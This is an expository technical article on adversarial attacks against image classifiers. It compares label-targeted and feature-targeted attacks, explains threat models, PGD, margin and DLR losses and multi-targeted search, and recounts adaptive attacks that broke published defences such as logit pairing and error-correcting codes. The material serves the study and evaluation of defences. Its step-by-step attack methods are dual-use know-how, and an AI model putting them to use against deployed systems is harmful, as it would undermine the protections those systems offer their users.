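# Label-targeted and feature-targeted adversarial attacks, and what each implies for evaluating defences

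## Adversarial examples and the parts of a threat model

An adversarial attack on a neural network is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes the network err. In the usual example, an attacker changes the pixel values of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and a network that had recognised the object now mislabels it. The idea is older than modern image recognition. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace it through work on spam filters in 2004 and date the first gradient-based attacks on neural networks to 2013.

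A label-targeted attack changes an input to make the network give it a label the attacker has chosen, such as classifying a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A feature-targeted attack changes the input to move the network's internal representation of it closer to that of another input, or further from that of the original. The two attacks may start from the same photograph, change its pixels by the same amount and produce the same wrong label. But a defence can withstand one and fail against the other, and how serious that failure is depends on what its designers said it would withstand.

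### Layers, logits and features

A classifier takes an input x (for an image, the list of its pixel values) and returns one of a fixed set of labels. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, describe a deep network as a chain of functions, for instance f(x) = f³(f²(f¹(x))), in which each function is a layer. A hidden layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants and applies a simple non-linear function to each entry of the result. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations. The vector of activations that x produces at a chosen inner layer is called the features, or representation, of x, usually written φ(x). The last layer outputs the logits, one score per class. A fixed formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities, and the class with the highest logit is the predicted label.

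In a chain like this, everything above the chosen layer depends on the input only through φ(x), so two images with exactly the same features must get the same label. But a label shows only which logit is largest, so a vast range of feature vectors shares each label, and an input's features can change a lot without changing the prediction.

Researchers measure a change to the input with an ℓ_p norm of the difference between the altered input x′ and the original x. The ℓ_0 norm counts how many pixels differ. The ℓ_2 norm is the straight-line distance between x and x′, which can stay small when many pixels each change a little. The ℓ_∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, however many pixels change.

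Most of the field uses the definition in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), under which x′ is an adversarial example for a natural input x if x′ is within some small distance ε of x, called the perturbation budget, and the classifier gets x′ wrong. With the ℓ_∞ norm and ε = 8/255, a common setting for small colour images, no pixel value may change by more than 8 steps on its 0–255 scale. The definition assumes that changes this small never alter what the picture shows, so a new label must be a mistake. Some papers also require that the classifier was right about x.

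*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) computes a classifier's accuracy against an attack as the fraction of test inputs it still labels correctly after the attack has altered them. Robust accuracy is that fraction under the strongest attack tried within the budget. Ideally, it would be measured on the worst x′ anywhere within the budget, but Carlini and colleagues note that nobody can usually compute this exactly. A reported robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case accuracy, and a better attack may lower it. Random testing is no substitute for attacks, because a system that fails one time in a billion will pass a million random trials with probability above 99.9%.

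### Projected gradient descent

Most attacks on neural networks look for x′ with gradients. Training a network means working out how the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is, changes with each weight, and then adjusting the weights to lower it. The attacker leaves the weights alone and works out how the loss changes with each pixel. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues proposed as a general-purpose attack, repeats a single update:

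x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇ℓ(f(x′), y)) )

Here y is the true label, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, the sign function keeps only the direction of change for each pixel, and α is the step size. The projection Π returns the result to the nearest point within the budget. For an ℓ_∞ budget, it clips every pixel to within ε of its original value.

A toy image has two pixels, x = (0.50, 0.30), and a classifier assigns it to one of two classes. The logit of the true class exceeds the other by a margin of 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.02, which starts at 0.12, so the classifier is right. The loss rises as the margin falls, so its gradient is negative in the first pixel and positive in the second. The step size α is 0.02, and the limit ε on the change to each pixel is 0.03. The first step leads to (0.48, 0.32), where the margin is 0.02 and the classifier is still right. The next step would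 lead to (0.46, 0.34), which changes each pixel by 0.04. This exceeds ε, so the projection moves the point to (0.47, 0.33). The margin there is 0.94 − 0.99 + 0.02 = −0.03, so the classifier is now wrong.

With a budget of 0.02, the attack would have stopped at a margin of 0.02 and failed. Because the toy margin is linear, every other attack would certainly have failed too. We can't be certain of this for real networks, because their loss surfaces are curved and a gradient step can stall where a better search would succeed. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) explains that PGD restarts from many random points around the input for this reason. Other attacks drop the fixed budget and look for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. Dong and colleagues call these perturbations "optimized" and the ones that PGD produces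 "constrained".

### Goal, knowledge and capabilities

A threat model states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues regard it as an integral part of a defence. Their argument draws more on the philosophy of science than on security. A scientific claim must be open to refutation by experiment, and a defence without a threat model is either trivially falsifiable or not falsifiable. Suppose a team claims only that its network resists adversarial examples. Read literally, the claim is easy to refute, because a critic can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog and call that a perturbation. But if the team may dismiss every such attack by saying that the change was too large or that no real attacker would know so much, no experiment can refute the claim. A claim that the network classifies a particular image correctly for every change of ℓ_2 norm up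 to 1.5 can be tested, because one counterexample would refute it.

The same rule applies to people who attack defences. An attack with ℓ_∞ perturbations below 0.1 may reveal something useful about a defence proposed for ℓ_2 perturbations up to 1.5, but Carlini and colleagues don't call it a break, because nobody claimed the defence would resist such an attack. This also holds for attacks on features. If an attacker moves a defended classifier's features for one image close to those of another without changing the label, the result is interesting but doesn't refute the designers' claims about labels.

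Two formulas cover the attacker's goals in most robustness papers. Dong and colleagues define an untargeted attack as one that achieves C(x′) ≠ y, where C(x′) is the predicted label, and a targeted attack as one that achieves C(x′) = y*, where y* is a class the attacker picked. Some attackers have narrower goals. For example, a malware author wants a malicious program to be classified as benign but gains nothing from the opposite error, so a defender may reasonably ignore that error.

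In the current edition (March 2025) of NIST's wider scheme, Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals by the property of the system that is harmed. Attacks on availability deny other users timely service, for example through inputs that make a network consume excessive time and energy. Attacks on privacy extract training data or details of the model. Attacks on integrity make the system perform badly at its intended task and produce predictions that suit the attacker. Adversarial examples belong under integrity, where the taxonomy calls them evasion attacks and describes them only in terms of classification. The attacker changes the class of a sample, either to a chosen one or to any wrong one. An attack that changes the features but not the label is therefore not evasion as the taxonomy describes it. It could still count as a violation of integrity if the system's job is to compare features,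 as in a face recognition system that matches a camera image to a stored one, because the general definition requires only that the system fail at its intended task.

An attacker's knowledge of the target ranges from white-box access, which includes the architecture and all the weights, to black-box access, which allows little more than sending inputs and reading outputs. Gray-box access covers the cases in between. Among black-box attacks, a score-based attack reads the logits or probabilities and can estimate a gradient from how they change between two nearly identical queries. A decision-based attack gets only the predicted label and usually needs far more queries. A transfer attack builds adversarial examples on a substitute network, and these often fool the target too. An attacker who runs PGD on inner features has to differentiate through the chosen layer, which requires white-box access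 to the target or a substitute network that resembles it.

Carlini and colleagues want defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs' principle, which allows a secret key but not a secret algorithm. A secret must be easy to replace if it leaks and impossible to extract through queries. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input can meet this standard, but a fixed random vector added to every output cannot, because anyone who knows the expected output can subtract it from the actual output to recover the vector.

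A threat model usually describes the attacker's capabilities by a norm and a budget, plus a limit on queries where access is black-box. NIST's list is again longer and includes control over the training data, weights and source code, though evasion needs only control over the inputs at test time. Nobody believes that real attackers confine themselves to ℓ_p balls. Carlini and colleagues justify the convention on the grounds that it is precise, and that a network which fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. Success under it is much weaker evidence that a network will withstand those conditions. The convention hardly fits malware detection, where an attacker may change a program as much as they like provided that it still runs and does its damage.

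A threat model defines what counts as a successful attack but leaves open how the attacker achieves it. Attackers can therefore use adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence, and Carlini and colleagues consider tests without one to be of very limited use. Their standard case is gradient masking, in which a defence distorts the gradients that PGD follows. PGD fails, but the adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can find them by switching to another loss or estimating the gradient from queries. Later work supports their view, including a study cited by Vassilev and colleagues that circumvented 13 defences with attacks tailored to each.

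### How papers fill in the three parts

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, July 2026) gives an example of a narrow claim. Its defence is for a model that runs as an online service. Before the service returns the logits for a query, it multiplies them all by one random positive number m, and it draws a new m for every query. This preserves the order of the logits, so the predicted label and the accuracy on ordinary inputs don't change. But an attacker who compares the scores of two nearly identical queries is comparing numbers on different scales.

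The attacker in their threat model knows the defence and its implementation but not m, and may send up to 10,000 queries. The perturbation budget in the main experiments is 0.05 in the ℓ_∞ norm. They define two goals, one objective for a chosen label and one for any wrong label. The passage headed "Threat Model" gives the access, the knowledge and the query limit, but the goals and the budget appear elsewhere in the paper, so the reader has to put the full claim together. Threat models are often scattered like this, which is one reason people argue about whether an attack was fair.

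The defence only makes score-based search harder. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the Square attack (a score-based random search that adds square patches of noise) fooled an undefended network on every image. With m between 0.5 and 1,000, its success rate fell to 43%. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that the method does little against attackers who read only labels. Because the defence never changes a label, it leaves the set of adversarial examples within the budget unchanged. An attacker with the weights can ignore the scaling and run PGD on the bare network, and any example that transfers to the bare network also transfers to the defended one.

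Adaptive attacks remain a concern even for that search. Dashtbani and colleagues test an attacker who averages over repeated queries to cancel the randomness in the secret multiplier m. Using ten queries per step raises the success rate from 40% to 55% when m ranges from 0.5 to 10, and from 36% to 43% when the range extends to 1,000. But in their threat model the service returns the scaled logits themselves, so an attacker can remove m without averaging or knowing its value, by dividing the returned vector by its own length. This works because m·z and z point in the same direction, and it preserves the sign of the margin between two classes. The averaging attack does not exploit this, so the measured success rates probably make the defence look stronger than it is under its own threat model.

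The same paper contains a clearer example of an adaptive attack, against another team's defence. AAA, published in 2022, alters the logits so that the attacker's loss follows a wave, and an attacker who always tries to reduce the loss gets stuck in a trough. The Square attack succeeded against one version of AAA on 45.8% of images. Dashtbani and colleagues changed the attack so that it reverses direction after ten attempts without progress. Success rose to 81.4%, but the average number of queries per successful example also rose, from about 115 to about 2,950. Measured robustness fell by more than half under the same threat model, with the same budget and an attacker who still saw only scores.

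Older defences often came with less complete threat models. Dong and colleagues assembled 16 models for their benchmark, two of them undefended, and listed the threat model that each of the other 14 had been trained or tested against. Six of the 14 entries include a norm and a budget, such as ℓ_∞ with ε = 8/255, two include only the norm, and six are marked "General", which means that the method could be used under any threat model. None includes the attacker's goal. Presumably the assumed goal was a wrong label, which is a safe guess for image classifiers but not when a network outputs something other than a label.

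### The goal, the loss and the place of the perturbation

Papers tend to use a single adjective to describe three separate parts of an attack: the goal, the loss and the location of the perturbation. The goal is the outcome that counts as success. The loss is the quantity that the attacker's optimiser increases or decreases to try to reach the goal. The attacker usually perturbs the input, but an experimenter can also perturb a hidden layer directly (an activation perturbation), in which case there may be no image that would produce the same change.

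In PGD, changing the attack's goal only requires changing the expression inside the gradient. The step size, projection and budget can stay the same. An untargeted attack increases the loss on the true label, while a label-targeted attack decreases the loss on the chosen label. A feature-targeted attack decreases the squared distance ‖φ(x′) − φ(g)‖², where g is a second image, called the guide.

| Attack | Goal | Loss | Place of the change |
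|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted PGD on a classifier | any wrong label | loss on the true label, upwards | input |
| Label-targeted PGD on a classifier | a chosen label | loss on the chosen label, downwards | input |
| Feature matching on a classifier | usually a wrong label | distance to the guide's features, downwards | input |
| Feature matching on a face matcher | a match with the guide's face | distance to the guide's features, downwards | input |
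| Activation perturbation | varies with the experiment | varies with the experiment | hidden layer |

The two rows on feature matching use the same loss in the same place, but they differ in what the defender must have claimed. Against a plain classifier, the attacker matches features because doing so tends to change the label too. Success still means a wrong label within the budget, which a claim of robustness already covers. "No x′ within ε gets a wrong label" is a claim about all the points near x, however an attacker finds them. If PGD on the true label's loss fails against a defence and feature matching succeeds, the defence was never robust in the sense claimed, and PGD merely failed to show it. The defender cannot reply that attacks on features lay outside the threat model, because a loss is not part of a threat model.

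When a system passes its features on to another component, the attacker's goal is to manipulate those features. Robust labels don't guarantee protection against this because, as noted earlier, features can change greatly while the label stays the same. The defender must also define how close two sets of features must be to count as a match, since distance is a matter of degree, while labels are either the same or different. Like "our network resists adversarial examples", the claim that "the attacker cannot imitate another input's features" is not falsifiable until someone specifies a layer, a distance measure and a threshold.

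One loss can serve both goals in a single run. *FDA Feature Disruptive Attack* (2019) presents an attack that scrambles an image's features without a guide image. The attack changes a classifier's label, usually to an unrelated class. The same images also corrupt the captions from systems built on those features, even though the attacker has no access to the captioning component. Whether this is an attack on labels or on features therefore depends on which system is under attack.

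### Competing names

Sabour, Cao and colleagues introduced the standard terms in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (2016). They called the familiar kind of adversarial image, made to disrupt classification, a "label adversary". They proposed a second kind, the "feature adversary", whose internal representation in the network also resembles that of another image, the guide. The attack minimises the squared distance between the features of the new image and those of the guide, subject to an ℓ_∞ limit on how far any pixel may move from the source image. This limit, which they write as δ, is the perturbation budget. The objective contains no label, but the network almost always gave the resulting image the guide's label. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, points out that the attacker supplies a target image and a layer instead of the target label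 used in other methods.

Later papers kept the terms but were less consistent about what kind of thing they referred to. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) uses both terms and treats feature adversaries as a variant of the problem, with its own objective. In the report on CleverHans, a widely used software library of attacks, Papernot and colleagues list feature adversaries as one of eleven methods, alongside PGD, with ε, a step size, a number of iterations and a layer as its settings. A user of the library would take it for another way to test a classifier. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018), which proposes a classifier that compares an input's features with those of training examples, introduces feature adversaries as attackers who want a particular representation rather than a misclassification, but then sorts the outcomes by predicted label. The attack's goal can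 legitimately be read as either a representation or a label, but a reader has to work out which one a given robustness figure refers to.

In computer security, "feature-targeted" has a third, unrelated meaning. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) divides attacks into label-indiscriminate (usually called untargeted), label-targeted and feature-targeted. It uses the last term for attacks that are set off only by inputs with a particular trigger, such as a certain value in a certain field. Most researchers would call that a backdoor. According to Vassilev and colleagues, a backdoor attacker needs control over training data as well as test inputs, which is much more power than any attack in the table above requires. Rosenberg and colleagues add that an attack can be both label-targeted and feature-targeted.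 A backdoor that sends every triggered input to one class would fit both descriptions.

Two more of their terms are easy to misread. "Features" in their survey are often measured properties of a file or a network session, which form the classifier's input, and a "feature-vector attack" changes these measurements without producing a file that would run. Their "threat model" consists of the attacker's knowledge and access to training data, with goals listed under "attack type", so an attacker could switch from seeking a wrong label to seeking a particular representation without changing the threat model. Carlini and colleagues would count that switch as a new threat model, for which a defence needs a new claim and new tests.

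*Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2021) uses "feature-level" in another sense, for attacks that alter the latent representation inside an image generator so that the picture changes in ways a person can see and describe. These features are the generator's, and are distinct from those of the classifier under attack. The paper's "copy/paste" attacks, in which pasting one natural image into another causes a chosen misclassification, are label-targeted.

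The least confusing convention is to use "feature-targeted" only for attacks that change the input and define their loss on the attacked network's internal features, and to state each attack's goal separately.

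## Attacks aimed at a label

Gradient steps cannot optimise the predicted label directly, because it stays constant as the input changes and then switches abruptly. The attacker must therefore optimise a smooth loss instead. Several losses suit the same goal, and switching between them can lower a defence's measured robust accuracy by ten points or more under the same threat model.

### Objectives for any wrong label and for a chosen one

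Let z₁, …, z_K be the logits of a K-class network on the altered input, y the true class and t a class the attacker has chosen. The softmax gives class i the probability p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j). The cross-entropy loss for a class is minus the logarithm of its probability, so for the true class it is −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j e^(z_j). The logit margin loss, which Carlini and Wagner proposed in 2017, is the highest logit among the other classes minus the true class's logit, so it is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong.

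| Attack | With cross-entropy | With logit margins |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | maximise −log p_y | maximise max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y |
| Label-targeted | minimise −log p_t | maximise z_t − max_{i≠t} z_i |
| Multi-targeted | minimise −log p_t for each t ≠ y in turn | maximise z_t − z_y for each t ≠ y in turn |

*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) introduced the multi-targeted attack, which runs once for each wrong class and keeps the best result. If the target class's logit z_t exceeds the correct class's logit z_y, the classifier can no longer return the correct label y, although a third class may have the highest logit. Each run has a target, but any wrong label counts as success, so Gowal and colleagues class it as an untargeted attack with an unusual loss.

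Suppose a classifier has three classes, cat, dog and truck, and the image shows a cat. To keep the arithmetic simple, the attacker can only brighten or darken the whole image. The change in brightness, δ, ranges from −1 (every pixel darkened by the full budget) to 1 (every pixel brightened by the full budget). The logits are 2.0 for cat, 1.0 + 0.9δ for dog and −1.0 − 3.2δ for truck.

| δ | Cat | Dog | Truck | Predicted label | Cross-entropy of cat | Margin loss |
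|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.2 | truck | 0.86 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | cat | 0.35 | −1.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | −4.2 | cat | 0.65 | −0.1 |

An adversarial example exists at δ = −1, but an untargeted attack that starts from the original image misses it. At δ = 0 the margin loss depends only on dog, the runner-up, and the loss rises as the picture gets brighter. PGD therefore moves to δ = 1, where dog still trails the correct class by 0.1, and stops there. PGD with cross-entropy ends at the same point. The cross-entropy gradient weights each wrong class's slope by that class's probability, so the dog term towards brighter (0.26 × 0.9 ≈ 0.23) is larger than the truck term towards darker (0.035 × 3.2 ≈ 0.11).

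A run that targets truck maximises −3.0 − 3.2δ, which rises steadily as the picture darkens and reaches 0.2 at δ = −1. The run that targets dog fails because dog never overtakes cat within the budget. The multi-targeted attack therefore succeeds in two runs. With two untargeted runs on the margin loss from random starting points, at least one would succeed only about 45% of the time, because a run has to start below δ ≈ −0.49, where truck is already ahead of dog.

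### Which goal is harder to reach

Because the target label t differs from the true label y, every label-targeted success is also an untargeted success. The reverse does not always hold, as the example of the attacker who needs the label dog shows. Across a test set, the images that an ideal attacker can push to one chosen label are a subset of those the attacker can push to some wrong label. If an image counts as robust unless the attacker gets the chosen label, robust accuracy against one target is therefore at least as high as untargeted robust accuracy.

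The untargeted set is exactly the union of the sets for all the wrong labels. An ideal multi-targeted attack and an ideal untargeted attack would therefore succeed on the same images, so any difference between them in practice comes from the optimiser. In real runs, an attack on a single target can also succeed where the untargeted attack fails, even though its goal is harder, as the attack on truck does above.

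This asymmetry explains a pattern noted in a footnote to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Papers proposing attacks mostly report targeted results, while papers proposing defences mostly report untargeted ones. Each kind of paper reports the result that implies the other, because an attacker who can reach a chosen class can also cause an error, and a model that resists all untargeted attacks also resists targeted ones.

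Some evaluations do use targeted attacks. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked a defence for speech recognition, they aimed at a chosen transcript, because an untargeted attack on speech typically just produces misspellings. Many researchers made a similar argument about ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and that argument led to some very optimistic robustness figures.

### Why separate targets make the search easier

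In a linear model, every logit is a linear function of the input. The margin loss is the maximum of several such functions, so it is convex, and where gradient ascent ends up can depend on where it starts. Cross-entropy is also convex. A single difference z_t − z_y is linear, so gradient ascent reaches its highest point from any start, and the best of these K − 1 points is also the highest point of the margin loss. Gowal and colleagues use this to prove that for a linear model the multi-targeted attack always finds the best perturbation, given one run per wrong class and a convex set of allowed inputs, such as the usual ℓ_2 and ℓ_∞ budgets.

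They also generated a million random linear classifiers that sort a single number into three classes. When an adversarial example existed, PGD with two random starts found one 96.16% of the time. The rate dropped to 92.39% when only one of the two wrong classes was within reach. A good classifier leaves few wrong classes within reach, so the ordinary attack is weakest on the models whose robustness people most want to know.

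The proof does not cover deep networks in general, but adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples generated during training, tends to produce networks that are nearly linear close to natural images. On CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues gave both attacks the same number of gradient steps. An adversarially trained model from Madry and colleagues kept 44.51% accuracy under tuned ordinary PGD and 44.05% under the multi-targeted attack. For a model trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, the figures were 53.70% and 53.07%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the ordinary attack was slightly stronger, reducing accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% under the multi-targeted attack. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to the MNIST model's irregular loss surface, on which many restarts help more than a better loss function.

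Differences of half a point hardly matter, but *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) reports larger ones. It compares several training methods on CIFAR-10, including its own, LLR, which penalises a network for behaving nonlinearly near each training image.

| Training method | Accuracy, untargeted attack | Accuracy, multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
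| Adversarial training | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| LLR | 54.95% | 52.81% |
| TRADES | 51.65% | 50.53% |

Adversarial training ranks first of the three methods in the untargeted column and last in the other, so choosing by untargeted accuracy would mean picking the weakest. LLR loses less accuracy, as the argument about linearity predicts, because even a simple attack is unlikely to search in the wrong direction when the loss surface is nearly linear.

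Some gains that seem to come from targeting a label come from the form of the loss. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows that rounding alone can make cross-entropy fail. If all the logits in the cat example were 100 times larger, every prediction would stay the same, but the probability of dog at δ = 0 would be about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The computer would round the gradient to zero, and PGD would not move.

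Their remedy is the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin loss by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so multiplying every logit by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged. In the example, it equals −1/3 at either scale. They also define a targeted version, with z_t − z_y as the numerator and a slightly different denominator.

One CIFAR-10 defence had 79.67% accuracy under an attack on cross-entropy, 44.50% under untargeted DLR and 41.16% under targeted DLR. Most of the fall came from replacing cross-entropy, and targeting lowered accuracy by about three more points. The targeted version was stronger in 35 of 36 cases across the CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models tested. The difference was usually a few points but reached 12.5. For a model trained with feature scattering, accuracy was 49.0% under the untargeted version and 37.3% under the targeted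 one.

The comparison somewhat favours targeted attacks, since Croce and Hein allowed nine targeted runs but only five untargeted restarts. The extra runs probably don't explain the largest gaps, because Gowal and colleagues found that ordinary PGD soon stopped improving as they added restarts.

*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found the margin loss the most reliable on average, though cross-entropy was stronger against some models. Using cross-entropy and a margin-type loss in different stages of one run lowered measured accuracy by about another percentage point on average.

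### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed adding a penalty to adversarial training for the distance between the logits of each clean training image and those of its adversarial version, so that the network would treat the two alike. On ImageNet, with ε = 16/255 and full access for the attacker, they reported 27.9% accuracy, compared with 3.9% for their own adversarial training without pairing and 1.5% for the best earlier method.

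Every ImageNet attack behind those figures took at most 10 steps and targeted either a random class or the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. Kannan and colleagues used targeted attacks because many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are nearly alike. An untargeted attack may only change the predicted label from one dog breed to a similar one, which they did not consider a meaningful failure. They were following a recommendation by Athalye and colleagues to use targeted attacks for ImageNet.

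Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, replied that the advice was meant for people evaluating attacks. For a defence, resisting randomly chosen targets is a weaker claim than resisting every error. They attacked the released model with up to 1,000 steps of PGD. Under random targets, the model classified 0.6% of images correctly, gave the attacker's chosen class on 98.6%, and gave a different wrong class on the remaining 0.8%. Under an untargeted attack, its accuracy was 0.1%.

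The defence failed even against targeted attacks, the threat model that Kannan and colleagues chose. Accuracy was 0.6% under targeted attack, and dropping the target only lowered it to 0.1%. The original attack had used too few steps. Engstrom and colleagues lowered accuracy significantly just by raising the number from 20 to 100 in the defenders' own evaluation code. The loss surface around the images was bumpier than an ordinary network's, so PGD needed more steps to succeed.

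The comparison with 27.9% is imperfect because the defenders, who accepted the result, told Engstrom and colleagues that the published figure came from different, unreleased models. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by measuring one released network under both weak and strong settings. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the network's accuracy against random targets was 31.8% with 10 steps, 10.0% with 400 larger steps and 3.6% with the best of 100 restarts.

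Mosbach and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 network trained with logit pairing kept 10.7% accuracy under their strongest untargeted attack, compared with 7.3% for adversarial training, both with a large budget of 16/255. They could not tell whether the difference was real robustness or another effect of a distorted loss surface.

### Feature denoising and random targets

A different ImageNet defence does show the gap that logit pairing seemed to show. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) added blocks that smooth a network's inner features, for instance by averaging each position with similar positions elsewhere in the image. They combined this with adversarial training and tested it against randomly drawn target labels, at the same budget of 16/255. Accuracy was 55.7% against 10 steps of PGD and 42.6% against 2,000, by which point further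 steps barely lowered it. The same network without the blocks had 39.2% accuracy at 2,000 steps.

Qin and colleagues tested the published networks on 1,000 images with an untargeted attack. The denoising network kept 7.5% accuracy, and the plain network kept 6.3%.

Their table also gives 38.0% for the denoising network under random targets, but this is the share of attacks that produced the chosen class. Xie and colleagues instead count how often the label stayed correct, whatever the target was. By that measure, the network scored 42.6% under random targets and 7.5% when the attacker could cause any error, a gap of about 35 points. The two teams used different test images and attack code, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but a weak optimiser is unlikely to explain most of it, given the 2,000 steps.

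The advantage of denoising also shrinks, from 3.4 points to 1.2, or 12 photographs out of 1,000. Gowal and colleagues found that the two networks performed equally well under the multi-targeted attack, and added that this need not conflict with what Xie and colleagues had shown about random targets. That is fair, because the original result still holds for random targets, but it does not extend to errors in general.

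A random-target test can also fail to distinguish between models. At a budget of 4/255, Qin and colleagues measured untargeted accuracies of 38.9% for denoising, 39.7% for adversarial training and 47.0% for LLR, while the random-target success rates were 0.4%, 0.5% and 0.4%. The random-target attack was so hard that it didn't reveal the eight-point difference in robustness. At 16/255, the untargeted attack is so easy that all three models' accuracies are below 8%. Qin and colleagues suspect that this budget is too large, since the altered pictures visibly contain parts of other objects.

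### Targets in adaptive attacks

A target label also helps the attacker by providing one consistent aim against defences with several components. In asymmetrical adversarial training, one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented, each class has its own detector, trained to give high scores to genuine members of the class and low scores to altered images from other classes. The "integrated" version uses an ordinary classifier to choose a label and rejects the input if that label's detector gives too low a score. The "generative" version has no separate classifier. It chooses the label whose detector gives the highest score and also rejects the input if that score is too low.

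The defenders had tested the integrated version with an adaptive attack that first fooled the classifier, then raised the highest score among all the wrong classes' detectors. This attack could end up targeting a detector that the defence would never use. If the classifier predicts "dog", for example, a high score from the truck detector doesn't help the attacker. Against the generative version, the defenders' loss was the highest score of any wrong detector. An attack can increase that loss without changing the prediction. If the correct class scores 3 and the wrong classes score 1 and 0, adding 2 to every score raises the loss from 1 to 3, but the correct class still has the highest score.

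Tramèr and colleagues first fixed a target class t. For the integrated version, they pushed the classifier to output t by a small margin and then raised only the output of the detector for t. For the generative version, they raised t's score relative to the highest other score until t led, and then raised it further so that the defence would accept the input. They ran 100 steps of PGD for each wrong class and kept the best result. With the threshold set so that the detectors reject 5% of clean images, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11% for the integrated version and from 55% to 37% for the generative one. Doubling the steps and adding ten restarts lowered robust accuracy by only one more point, so these figures are probably close to the true robustness. The attack introduced the new loss and the multiple targets together, so it is unknown how much each contributed.

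For another defence they do report the intermediate step. This defence assigns each class a codeword of zeros and ones, trains a separate binary network for each bit, and returns the class whose codeword is nearest to the outputs. The redundancy should correct a few wrong bits, as error-correcting codes do in communications. The defenders reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, and nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. The second figure cannot be right, because with pixel values between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same flat grey, and no classifier can then get more than one class in ten right.

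The cause was a numerically unstable chain of functions between the networks' outputs and the loss. Tramèr and colleagues removed a sigmoid and a logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with the margin loss. This untargeted attack reduced accuracy to below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes from five random starts and counted success at any step, even if later steps undid it, which brought accuracy under 5%. Repairing the loss therefore accounted for at least 37 points of the roughly 52-point drop in accuracy.

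### What AutoAttack combines

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that different teams could measure robustness in the same way without tuning an attack for each defence. It runs four attacks on each image and counts the defence as having failed on that image if any of them succeeds.

| Part | Goal within the run | Method |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | any wrong label | PGD with an automatic step size, 100 steps |
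| APGD with DLR | nine target classes in turn | the same search on the targeted DLR loss |
| FAB | nine target classes in turn | search for the smallest change that crosses into the target class |
| Square attack | any wrong label | random search with 5,000 queries and no gradients |

APGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far if fewer than three-quarters of recent steps increased the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. They cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10, making the attack fully multi-targeted there, but only nine of the 999 on ImageNet.

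Croce and Hein used targets partly for effectiveness and partly to reduce computation. The untargeted form of FAB needs the gradients of all the logits at every step, which takes too much computation with 1,000 classes, while the targeted form compares only two classes at a time. They left cross-entropy untargeted because that form is standard and worked best against randomised defences, for which they drop the targeted losses.

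Across 49 deterministic models from published defences, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, and the gap exceeded ten points in 13. APGD with targeted DLR was the most reliable of its component attacks. On every model, it measured a robust accuracy less than 12 points above the lowest found by any component, whereas APGD with cross-entropy measured 89.48% on one model that scored 0.00% under targeted DLR. AutoAttack has since become the basis of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that covered more than 120 defence models by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), though AutoAttack cannot directly test many defences that reject inputs.

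### Which targets, and which mistakes matter

A targeted success rate also depends on how the target is chosen. In *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025) chose targets by how close their meaning was to the true class, using either the lexical database WordNet or one of three pretrained models. They ran five attacks on three ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Depending on the source of the similarity scores, attacks reached the closest class 46% to 56% of the time on average, and the most distant class 39% to 44% of the time. With scores from CLIP, a model trained on images and text together, the gap was about 16 points.

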